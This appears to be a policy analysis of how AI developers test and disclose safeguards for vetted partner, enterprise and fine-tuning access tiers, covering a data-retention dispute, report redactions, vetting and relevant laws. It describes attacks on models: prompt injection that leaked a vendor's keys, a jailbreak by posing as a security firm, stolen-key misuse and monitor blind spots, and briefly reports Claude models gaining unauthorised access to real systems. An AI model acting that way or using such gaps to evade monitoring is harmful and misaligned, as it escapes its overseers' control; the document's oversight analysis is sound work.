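Developers may more readily accept independent investigations after an incident because these have a narrower purpose. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review what happened in July, and Anthropic was planning to work with METR to review three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Such reviews can uncover how safeguards failed in practice, but they aren't a substitute for testing a tier in advance, since they begin only after something has gone wrong and the developer or evaluator has noticed it.

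### What transparency ratings measure

Transparency ratings can show whether a developer discloses its tests, but a high score doesn't mean that its safeguards work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, awards developers points for publishing particular kinds of information. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. Both rate each company as a whole, without separate results for its general, enterprise, fine-tuning and partner tiers.

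A company that publishes excellent tests of its chat product and nothing about its partner programme might still get a good overall grade in the AI Safety Index. The index does include some relevant details, such as the comparison of fine-tuning services described earlier, but the overall grade doesn't show them.

The G7 questionnaire has the same limitation. It asks whether an organisation uses outside experts and how it tests a model before moving it beyond development. In its answers, OpenAI describes its work with red-teamers and government institutes but does not say which access tiers they tested. It adds that GPT-4o's red-teamers had several months with versions at different stages of training and protection, which is useful information about effort. Raters could ask for the same information about each tier, and record separately whether the developer tested it, let outsiders test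 it, and published the results.

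## Do commercial pressure and confidentiality explain the thinner evidence?

Developers decide most of what outsiders can test and read about privileged tiers. They may have commercial reasons to allow little, since strict safeguards can drive customers away. They also owe many customers confidentiality. The best evidence on commercial pressure comes from a dispute over data retention between June and November 2026.

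### The retention dispute

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic starts keeping prompts and outputs from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) | Some attacks only become visible across many requests |
| 14 August | Anthropic defends the rule in its second risk report | Retention is "essential" against such attacks |
| 19 August | OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing, which keeps ZDR | Software can find patterns without showing OpenAI the content |
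| 1 September | Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and gives eligible customers ZDR on Fable until it is ready | Many customers found retention difficult, especially in regulated industries |
| 23 November | Anthropic releases a beta of EFS, with the 30 days of records in the customer's own cloud | Customers keep control while Anthropic's software still looks for attacks |

The June rule took away a privilege that only some businesses had. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Forrester's analyst note *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called the rule a huge adjustment for enterprises. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their own use of the models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic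 softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, enterprise customers still disliked the policy after Anthropic said it would not apply a similar rule to its latest Opus model.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the August risk report, in which Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be "unpopular with customers" and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it too. A bank that objected to retention could switch to OpenAI if only Anthropic required it, but would have no alternative if every developer did.

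OpenAI previewed its alternative five days after the report came out. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic changed course. On its launch page for Fable 5.1, Anthropic presented the change as a response to customer feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards".

The reversal was probably less sudden than it appears from these dates. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so Anthropic may have written the passage weeks before publishing it. Metz notes that Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was developing a system with customer-held storage. The November beta came four days after Anthropic's stock market debut, but Anthropic had promised in September to release it in the autumn, so we can infer little about its motives from the timing.

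### What the dispute shows

Anthropic changed how it monitors customers and gave their feedback as a reason, so we don't need to infer their influence from the timing. Competition probably mattered too, since Anthropic had named it as a risk.

The change also temporarily weakened a safeguard, at least by Anthropic's own standards, because eligible customers could use Fable without the retention Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic may have judged these customers low-risk, or decided that a few months without retention were acceptable.

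The rule's effect on Anthropic's sales is harder to determine. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that Opus 5 overtook Fable after Opus 5 launched in late July, citing figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. The retention rule may have contributed, but Opus 5 is also cheaper, and the US government had limited Fable's rollout in June. Anthropic could separate these causes by comparing Fable sales to customers with and without ZDR, before and after 1 September, but no such comparison appears to be public.

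The dispute does not show that commercial pressure reduced testing. Evidence of that might be a developer cancelling a planned test to meet a launch date, or a customer's contract barring red-teamers from its deployment. No such case appears to be public. The pressure may even have increased work on monitoring, since both companies built new monitoring systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim that customers can have privacy without losing protection. OpenAI believes it can safely offer its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. Anthropic promises "complete privacy" and calls EFS "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use". Neither has backed its claim with detection rates, and both had a strong commercial reason to reassure customers.

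Customers have their own reasons to want good monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or API key against the customer it belonged to, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. The head of information security at Wells Fargo, an American bank, told Help Net Security that his company helped shape EFS "because our industry needs [these safeguards]". Such customers objected less to monitoring than to letting Anthropic hold the records.

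### What customers have to keep secret

Some customers objected because of their legal duties. Willing reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data with Anthropic would violate privacy frameworks and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

That claim is too sweeping as a statement of law, because the GDPR can permit a company to store personal data for 30 days. It requires a legal basis, a specific purpose and a storage period no longer than necessary, and it makes a hospital responsible for choosing suppliers that protect patients' data. A hospital might meet these conditions with Anthropic's retention rule, but it would have to do the legal work and accept the risk of getting it wrong.

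Other duties depend on the customer's work. A law firm may have promised a client that no outside company will store its documents. A bank advising on an unannounced takeover may have to control who learns about the deal, so even one Anthropic reviewer opening a flagged conversation could be a problem. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the resulting requirement: "The person doing that review needs to be one of their own".

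American healthcare organisations need a special contract before a supplier can handle patient records for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* refers customers with such contracts to a separate list of the configurations in which they can use the company's strongest models. Where a provider stores records also matters. Willing points out that a provider can delete prompts immediately and still hold other records of the interaction in a country whose authorities can demand them.

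These duties limit what a developer can learn from real traffic, but they don't prevent tests with invented traffic. A red team can pose as a dishonest employee of a fictional law firm without seeing any client's documents. Confidentiality can therefore explain the lack of public figures on how much misuse developers miss among enterprise customers, but not the lack of results from simulated attacks.

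One of Anthropic's failures shows how much developers can learn from stored traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the incident, which Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the records of what the classifiers would have flagged.

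Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the conversations. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them for harmful biological content, and the search returned 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

If the same fault had affected customers with ZDR for 11 months, Anthropic would have had no conversations to search. Under EFS, there would have been 30 days of records, and Anthropic would have needed the customer's cooperation to investigate anything its software flagged. The evidence about those tiers would therefore be thinner even if they had been tested as much as the others.

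### Redactions in risk reports

Developers also have their own secrets to protect. Since its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic has removed some text from its risk reports before publication because the text might help people misuse a model, or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. In a footnote to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it made one cut to protect intellectual property.

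Several groups can read the unredacted versions. For the April update, Anthropic listed its internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly and some external reviewers. It asks all reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. METR saw all the redacted text in the 2025 pilot.

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material available to the evaluators: a version with five passages that the public one lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The evaluators try to point out which of their conclusions rest on nonpublic evidence, so readers can see where they have to take METR's word.

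Outside review is not guaranteed for every report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and external review, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review. The Next Web reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

That report has some substantial redactions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left out specific weaknesses in the system that monitors how its own staff and AI agents use its models, to keep those details out of search engines and training data. The report also lists ten security controls but removes caveats about six of them without identifying the six.

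Anthropic redacted one incident completely. It had asked Mythos 5 to review the draft, and it published the model's criticism that Anthropic could have given a more abstract account and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. A model's review of its own developer is hardly independent, but by publishing it Anthropic at least told readers that something important was missing.

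The redactions whose subject is identifiable mostly concern monitoring inside Anthropic, the security of the weights or the model's own behaviour, and none concerns a test of partner or enterprise access. But the February report removes even the title of one appendix, so some redacted text could cover such tests. An outside reviewer could say in one sentence whether it does, without revealing any details.

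Redactions also make Anthropic look more secretive than other developers, but it may not be, because a developer that leaves a subject out of its report has nothing to redact.

### Other possible explanations

The table lists five reasons besides commercial pressure and confidentiality that could also explain the thin evidence, and what we would expect to find if each were correct.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
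|---|---|
| Few customers, so few attackers | Developers test larger tiers more, or say that a small tier doesn't need an assessment |
| Tests with safeguards off are enough | A developer gives this as its reason for not attacking the partner version |
| Publication would help attackers | People who have read unredacted reports confirm that tests of these tiers exist |
| Too few skilled testers | Evaluators turn down work on privileged tiers because they lack staff |
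| Reports follow public launches | Reports that aren't tied to a launch cover these tiers better |

### Few customers, few attackers

Anthropic has used a version of this reasoning. In the April update, it said the report did not consider risks from external use of Mythos Preview because the model was not on general release, which greatly reduced those risks. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic acknowledged that general availability had created new ways for harm to occur. Both statements concern harm that the model might cause by itself, not deliberate misuse by customers, but they show that a model's limited release can affect what Anthropic assesses.

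The explanation fits small partner programmes best. It fits enterprise access poorly, because large companies can have thousands of employees using a model under zero data retention. It also doesn't fit fine-tuning, which has fewer users than the chat products but has attracted many published attacks. To test the explanation properly, we would need the number of accounts and the rate of attempted misuse in each tier, but developers don't appear to publish either figure.

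The contractor incident suggests that some gaps are simply oversights. Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". These platforms gave tens of thousands of people access without the biological classifiers, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them could not have screened out attackers, even less capable ones. Anthropic had overlooked this group rather than judged it too small to matter, and it now thinks that other similar problems are more likely than it had assumed.

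### Tests without safeguards, and fear of helping attackers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that the cyber safeguards were deliberately off in the outside evaluations that led to this summer's incidents. It doesn't say whether Anthropic believes such tests make it unnecessary to attack the partner version.

Anthropic clearly doesn't hold that view about general access, since it paid several companies to attack Fable's safeguards. It could hold it about cyber partners, whose access has fewer safeguards to attack. It could hardly hold it about customers with ZDR, because the real-time classifiers still apply to them and the main thing missing is the stored records. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly given this view as its reason for not testing a tier.

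Anthropic gives the risk of helping attackers as one of its two grounds for redaction. This is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the exact gaps in a monitoring system, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place, how many hours it lasted or how often the attackers succeeded. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures of this kind for the general versions of their models.

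Anthropic has even published performance figures for its internal monitors. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of some other traffic. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most true alarms.

Similar figures for customer traffic might be somewhat more useful to attackers, because outsiders can become customers more easily than they can get inside Anthropic. But the company could publish a detection rate for a whole tier without revealing which conversations its software examines. If METR or another reviewer confirmed that the redacted text contained such figures, fear of misuse would be a good explanation for why they aren't public. Without that confirmation, fear of misuse is a better explanation for missing details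 than for missing tests.

### Too few testers

Good attackers do seem to be scarce. From the August report, thezvi concludes that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are. Anthropic aims for its own red-teamers to outperform all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, which suggests that they don't yet. When Anthropic wanted an outside attack on its internal monitoring in February and March, a single METR employee spent three weeks on it and found several new vulnerabilities, so a small amount of expert time can be very productive.

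If skilled people are scarce, it makes sense to assign them first to the version that anyone can use. But we don't know whether evaluators have turned down work on privileged tiers for lack of staff, or whether developers ever offered it. Evaluators could publish how many such offers they have declined without naming the developers.

A shortage of people also can't explain the lack of automated tests, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both built software that attacks the general versions of their models. Running it against a partner configuration would take computing time and some adjustment, but not a new team of experts.

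### Reports that follow public launches

Anthropic times its system cards to model launches, but it expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. If the launch schedule explains the gaps in the system cards, the risk reports should contain more evidence on privileged tiers.

Commercial pressure and confidentiality explain some of the thinner evidence, but Anthropic can report on special versions of its models outside a public launch. The February report has separate assessments of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and of Claude Gov, a version for government customers, though these cover whether the models themselves might misbehave, not whether a customer could misuse them. The August report disclosed the failure on the contractor platforms, which had continued through several model releases.

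OpenAI's practice suggests the same. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber as a separate model and gave it its own system card. Daybreak Blue changes the safeguards on existing models, and it appears in those models' cards mainly as a set of completion rates. Private Safety Processing and EFS also apply to existing models, and the companies introduced them in announcements rather than system cards.

Neither of Anthropic's two kinds of report is an obvious place to describe how well safeguards hold for security partners. The attacks described in the system cards mostly target the version for general release. The risk reports could fill this gap, but as ai.rud.is points out, offensive cyber is not one of the four threats they assess. It has no chapter or risk rating, even though cyber incidents were the main reason for changes throughout the August report.

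This explanation fits more of the gaps than the other four, and it doesn't require anyone to have hidden anything. Anthropic could easily test it by adding a cyber chapter and a section on partner access to its next risk report, and publishing any results there or saying that it has none.

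## Is lighter testing justified when customers are vetted?

Developers may test a tier less because it has few customers, but that alone doesn't justify lighter testing. They do have a serious argument for it when the customers are vetted.

### The case for lighter testing

With general access, an attacker can sign up with a throwaway email address, try jailbreaks repeatedly and open a new account after a ban. A vetted security company has signed a contract and given its name, which most criminals would rather not do. If its staff use the model to write ransomware, the developer can cut the company off, sue it and hand its records to the police.

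A developer can also watch a small group more closely. Reviewing each of 1,000 vetted accounts for ten minutes a month would take about 170 hours, roughly one full-time job. Doing the same for a million general accounts would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers.

Strict safeguards would also block the work the tier exists for. Defenders join Daybreak because the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol rarely writes the exploits they ask for. OpenAI describes the aim as "reducing unnecessary friction" in authorised defensive work. Such access can also benefit the public. Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch over 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. If Anthropic had spent another month testing before giving Mozilla access, those flaws might have stayed open a month longer.

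Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) applies similar reasoning to biology. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stricter protections that Anthropic turned on for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic decided to exempt some customers from the new classifiers to avoid "blanket restrictions that might hinder legitimate use" by scientists. To qualify, an organisation must already have a relationship with Anthropic, which checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. The exemption covers only certain classifier actions. Anthropic keeps monitoring the customer and can turn the classifiers back on if it finds signs of misuse.

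Anthropic also thinks exemptions help protect the general version, because scientists who can apply for one have less reason to look for jailbreaks. This is plausible, though it would be hard to measure.

OpenAI makes a more modest claim for its own checks. *Request Daybreak Access*, the programme's application form, says they are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI expects them to reduce the risk in combination with its other cyber safeguards, so that it can offer riskier capabilities to more defenders. That is reasonable, since no bank expects identity checks to stop all fraud. But if OpenAI accepts some misuse, its case depends on how much misuse occurs.

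### "Equivalent levels of assurance"

Anthropic's redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reproduces its policy's separate requirements for general and trusted-user access. Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from "generally accessible systems". For trusted users, Anthropic instead had to show that other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". These controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response.

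This is a good rule, because it lets a developer skip a test only if it has something equally convincing to replace it. The public version of the report doesn't show that Anthropic had such a replacement. It contains several pages of results for the general safeguards. In a public contest, for instance, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight, which took them an average of 50 hours.

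In a two-sentence section on access controls, Anthropic states that it lets some customers with a legitimate need use models without the classifiers, and that it vets them manually. Later in the report, it considers an attacker who gets approved as a trusted customer or steals such a customer's API key (the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the developer). It judges this "overall unlikely", citing its vetting, its monitoring of usage and leaked keys, and its security requirements for trusted users. The report gives no figures on how often reviewers reject applicants or how quickly Anthropic notices a stolen key, though the unredacted version may contain more detail.

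### A worked example

A simple formula shows what equivalence would require:

expected successes = accounts × share malicious or compromised × chance of success

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Tier | Accounts | Share malicious or compromised | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Vetted access | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
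| Vetted access, more credential theft | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 9 |

The argument for vetting holds in the first two rows. An attacker with a vetted account nearly always succeeds, but there is only one, compared with 100 in the general tier.

In the third row, attackers control ten of the 1,000 vetted accounts instead of one. The customers, contracts and safeguards are the same, but we expect ten times as many successes. The two tiers are equally risky when the share of vetted accounts that attackers control is about 0.0011, or just over one in 1,000. A developer would have to know this share quite precisely to claim that the tiers are equally risky.

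In this example, a jailbreak test of the vetted version could raise the estimated chance of success from 0.9 to at most 1, which would add only 0.1 expected successes. A test of the general version would add four if it showed that the chance there was 0.05. Developers are therefore right to spend most of their jailbreak testing on general access. But they should probably test vetting and account security more thoroughly for the vetted tier, because a mistake about the share can change the result tenfold. Testing monitoring would also be useful, since good monitoring could lower the 0.9.

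The formula can understate the risk of vetted access in two ways. It counts every success equally, although a success with a model like GPT-6 Cyber could do more damage than one with a weaker general model. It also gives only an average, which doesn't show the chance that a single break-in at a software supplier exposes many customers' keys at once.

### Which of these numbers are public?

Developers have published the most about the chance of success. For general access, the four contestants out of 339 are about 1.2%, which happens to be close to the invented 0.01. That percentage isn't an estimate for current products, because the contestants attacked an older classifier that all 339 had already beaten once. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. For vetted access, OpenAI's completion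 rates of 90% for ordinary exploits under Daybreak Blue and 95% for advanced requests to GPT-5.6-Cyber are similar to the invented 0.9. But an attacker may need many completed requests, and OpenAI may stop him before he has them.

Outsiders have to rely on occasional press figures to learn how many accounts each tier has. One such figure is that about 30 partners received an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

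The share of malicious or compromised accounts has the biggest effect on the result for vetted customers, but the least public evidence. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That would match the example's share of 0.0001 if Anthropic had about 8.3 million accounts, but we don't know whether it does. A count of bans also leaves out every attacker Anthropic missed. A count of bans and stolen logins among vetted customers alone would be more useful, and publishing it would reveal very little to attackers.

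### Stolen customer credentials

Credential theft is a real problem for AI developers, but the known cases don't show what share of accounts is affected. When Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it said, without giving a number, that some recent misuse had involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of enterprise customers.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes two long-running cases. In the first, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took a company's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

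In the second, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, relying entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist had found the keys in public software containers and rotated between them, so the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets. Anthropic disrupted both operations but doesn't explain what first alerted it to them.

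Both cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic doesn't say whether the customers whose keys were stolen had zero data retention or any exemption from classifiers, so the thefts may not have involved vetted access. They still matter for vetted access because a thief gets whatever exemptions the key's owner has. At one exploit every two hours, the rate in the earlier example of a stolen partner login, three weeks would be enough for about 250 exploits.

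Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, that made a business of such thefts. Its members collected customer credentials from public sources and used them to log in to accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then altered what the services could do and resold access with instructions for making harmful content, such as fake intimate images of celebrities.

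Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its complaint, Microsoft alleges that one of them also used what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so the problem wasn't limited to Azure.

Resale weakens the argument that vetted tiers are safe because they are small. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the group's proxies had over 3,500 users. Microsoft doesn't confirm the number, but a thief could share one approved account with many unvetted people.

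The threat of legal liability had an effect in this case, as some members of the group turned on each other after the lawsuit. But a contract binds the customer, who here was a victim. The developer has to find the thief before it can sue him, and he may live in a country where a judgment is hard to enforce.

### Attempts to reach restricted models

Anthropic reports that criminal groups have tried to use AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes to reach models that aren't on general release. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated evaluation system, and the system disclosed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The same attacker then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

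Another group may have succeeded. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a Bloomberg report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) summarises the report as saying that a small group, including a worker at an Anthropic contractor, guessed where the model was located using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

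The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model ever since and still had access. The group had reportedly run no cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware adds that the group stuck to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention.

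That week Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating but did not confirm the access, and said it had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's environment. If Bloomberg's account is right, vetting partners did not keep the group out, because nobody in it had to apply. It is also unclear whether Anthropic knew about the access before Bloomberg did.

The September threat report contains some evidence in favor of vetted access. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026. The report's only misuse case involving either model was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for less than three months by then, and Anthropic can only count what it detects. A group that used Mythos to build websites might have gone undetected.

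The table compares the cases of unauthorised access.

| Case | Tier involved | How it came to light | Test that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Business customer's key; no exemption mentioned | Anthropic detected it; method not given | Misuse a volunteer customer's key and time the response |
| Hacktivist campaign | Several customers' keys; no exemption mentioned | Anthropic detected it; method not given | The same, with the misuse mixed into the customer's normal traffic |
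| Storm-2139 | Azure OpenAI customers; no relaxed filters mentioned | Not given | Leave a test key in a public place and time how long it works |
| Mythos Preview (reported) | Restricted model, through a contractor | Bloomberg report; unclear whether Anthropic already knew | Give a tester a contractor's login and see which models the tester can reach |

The jailbreak tests in the system cards would have covered little of this. They might have caught the tricks that Storm-2139 used to get around Azure's filters, but they wouldn't have covered how the group gained access, because developers give testers access from the start.

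### Has anyone tested the vetting?

An attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows why customer checks are worth having. According to Fortune (2025), the attackers got Claude to help them by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude couldn't check this, but a vetting team could have looked up the firm and phoned it. But attackers who fool a vetting team gain much more than they would by fooling a model in one conversation, because they get continuing access with fewer safeguards.

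Anthropic's two reports from May 2025 describe its access controls but give no results from testing them with false applications. OpenAI's application form doesn't mention such a test either, though a form is an unlikely place to report one. Both companies may have tested their vetting privately or published results elsewhere. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned stronger measures to keep unauthorised users out of Daybreak.

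Anthropic's threat report describes ways that criminals get past identity checks. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model also used bots to open accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces. The bots completed the sign-up, including automated identity checks, and the criminal saved the verified accounts for later. In another scheme, victims completed a real identity check on a lookalike website while the attacker captured the verified session. The check correctly identified the victim, but the attacker then used the account. The physical security key that OpenAI requires from individual Daybreak members should make it harder to log in to a stolen account, but it may not stop someone who has taken over an open session.

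A professional record isn't reliable evidence that a customer can be trusted either. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. In a separate case, a member of an espionage group had interned at a security company. Either person could have listed real, relevant experience on an application.

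A developer could measure how well its reviewers detect such applicants by having testers submit false applications. If the testers submitted 60 and the reviewers rejected them all, the 95% upper bound on the share that would get through would be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup>, or about 5%. If 20 real criminals applied and 5% of them got through, we would expect one malicious account. Among 1,000 vetted accounts, that is the share of 0.001 in the second row of the worked example. The developer should also publish how many honest applicants its reviewers reject, because a team that rejected everyone would also pass this test.

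Anthropic could test its defences against theft even more cheaply. It pays outside firms to search for leaked API keys, especially those belonging to organisations with exemptions. It could create an exempt account for a fictional company, leave the key in a public code repository and publish how many hours passed before someone disabled the key. In 2025 it said it would do something similar for the general version, using traffic from its bug bounty to check how well its monitoring spots people who get past the classifiers.

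### Insiders

False applications can't be used to detect dishonest employees at a real partner. The criteria in Anthropic's 2025 reports cover the organisation but not its individual employees. Partners may run their own background checks, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it requires them. Many vendors' screening of contractors for Anthropic's rating platforms was weak, which isn't reassuring.

Insiders also make it harder to say how small a vetted tier is, because one account can have many users. Suppose the 1,000 accounts in the example belong to organisations with 100 users each, and one user in 10,000 is dishonest, the same share as in the general tier. Ten of the 100,000 users are then dishonest. If each has a 0.9 chance of success, we would expect nine successes, as many as in the row with more credential theft, even if no credentials are stolen.

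The real share may be much lower, because employees have more to lose than anonymous users. They could lose their jobs or go to prison, and their employer knows who they are. But these risks deter them only if someone can trace a request to the person who sent it. If a whole team shares one API key, the developer may see only the company's name. A former employee who kept a copy of the key may also still be able to use it.

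Developers could settle much of this by publishing how many people typically use an approved organisation's access, what share of them have their own login, and how soon partners remove access for people who leave. Partners are better placed than developers to collect these numbers, and developers could require partners to report them as a condition of access.

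## Do laws and audits require evidence for each tier?

None of the main laws on advanced AI models explicitly requires a developer to test and disclose the safeguards of every configuration it deploys. The European Union's code of practice comes closest because it asks developers to report how versions of a model differ in their safeguards. The American state laws mostly let developers decide whether a partner version needs separate evidence.

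| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Required outside check | Who gets the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Evaluation by independent experts, with exceptions (Code) | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | The public, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None | The public, with redactions |
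| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | The auditor; the state and the public get a redacted report |

### What the EU counts as a model

The AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, so a developer may show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

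According to the Code, one model can have many versions, including versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations". A duty concerning "the model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Mythos 5.1 would probably count because it is very capable and has fewer safeguards. Fable 5.1 would probably count because anyone can use it. The insurer's fine-tuned variant of an older model probably wouldn't count, but the Code's list is not exhaustive.

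A developer that signs the Code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards and risks differ. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, compare scores across versions, and explain the limitations of the safeguards.

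The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. The more a developer's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. This testing requirement is the strongest basis in these rules for demanding evidence about partner access. The Code lists restricting API access to vetted users as a safeguard, and Anthropic's case for giving security partners access to Mythos depends heavily on vetting and monitoring. On a natural reading, Anthropic would have to test both in depth. But the Code treats this testing as part of "model evaluations", so a developer could argue that the requirement doesn't cover testing its vetting with a false application, because that would test its staff and not its model.

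Developers also can't easily reuse the general version's results. The Code lets them skip some work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. The comparison is between individual versions, and it fails if a known difference in safeguards could materially increase the risk. It would be hard to show that a version without cyber classifiers meets that condition. Clymer and colleagues' "conservative proxy" rule also makes reuse difficult.

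Before release, independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the developer can't find anyone suitable. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than the few days in which AISI attacked Fable 5's final safeguards before launch. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access to two versions:

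- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question, which for hacking could be GPT-6 Cyber if OpenAI offers it in the EU
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

Neither has to come with a partner's account, so evaluators could receive both and still learn nothing about vetting or account monitoring. The Code protects evaluators from retaliation if they follow certain rules, and it normally prevents the developer from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

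A developer must update its Model Report if something seriously weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable. In September 2026, Anthropic exempted some customers from the data retention it had called essential in August. If its report on Fable relied on that retention, the exemption was a strong reason to update the report. The Code also lists privacy-preserving logging as an example of monitoring, so it doesn't force developers to choose between keeping every prompt and having no records.

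### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026. The two laws have very similar duties and definitions, which appear in AGORA's unofficial copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

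Both apply to frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If a developer of such models has over $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

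"Deploying" a model includes making it available to a third party for use or modification, so it covers giving access to vetted partners and fine-tuning customers. It doesn't cover giving people access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI might be able to use that exception for Astra's "alpha testers", depending on what they mainly did with the model.

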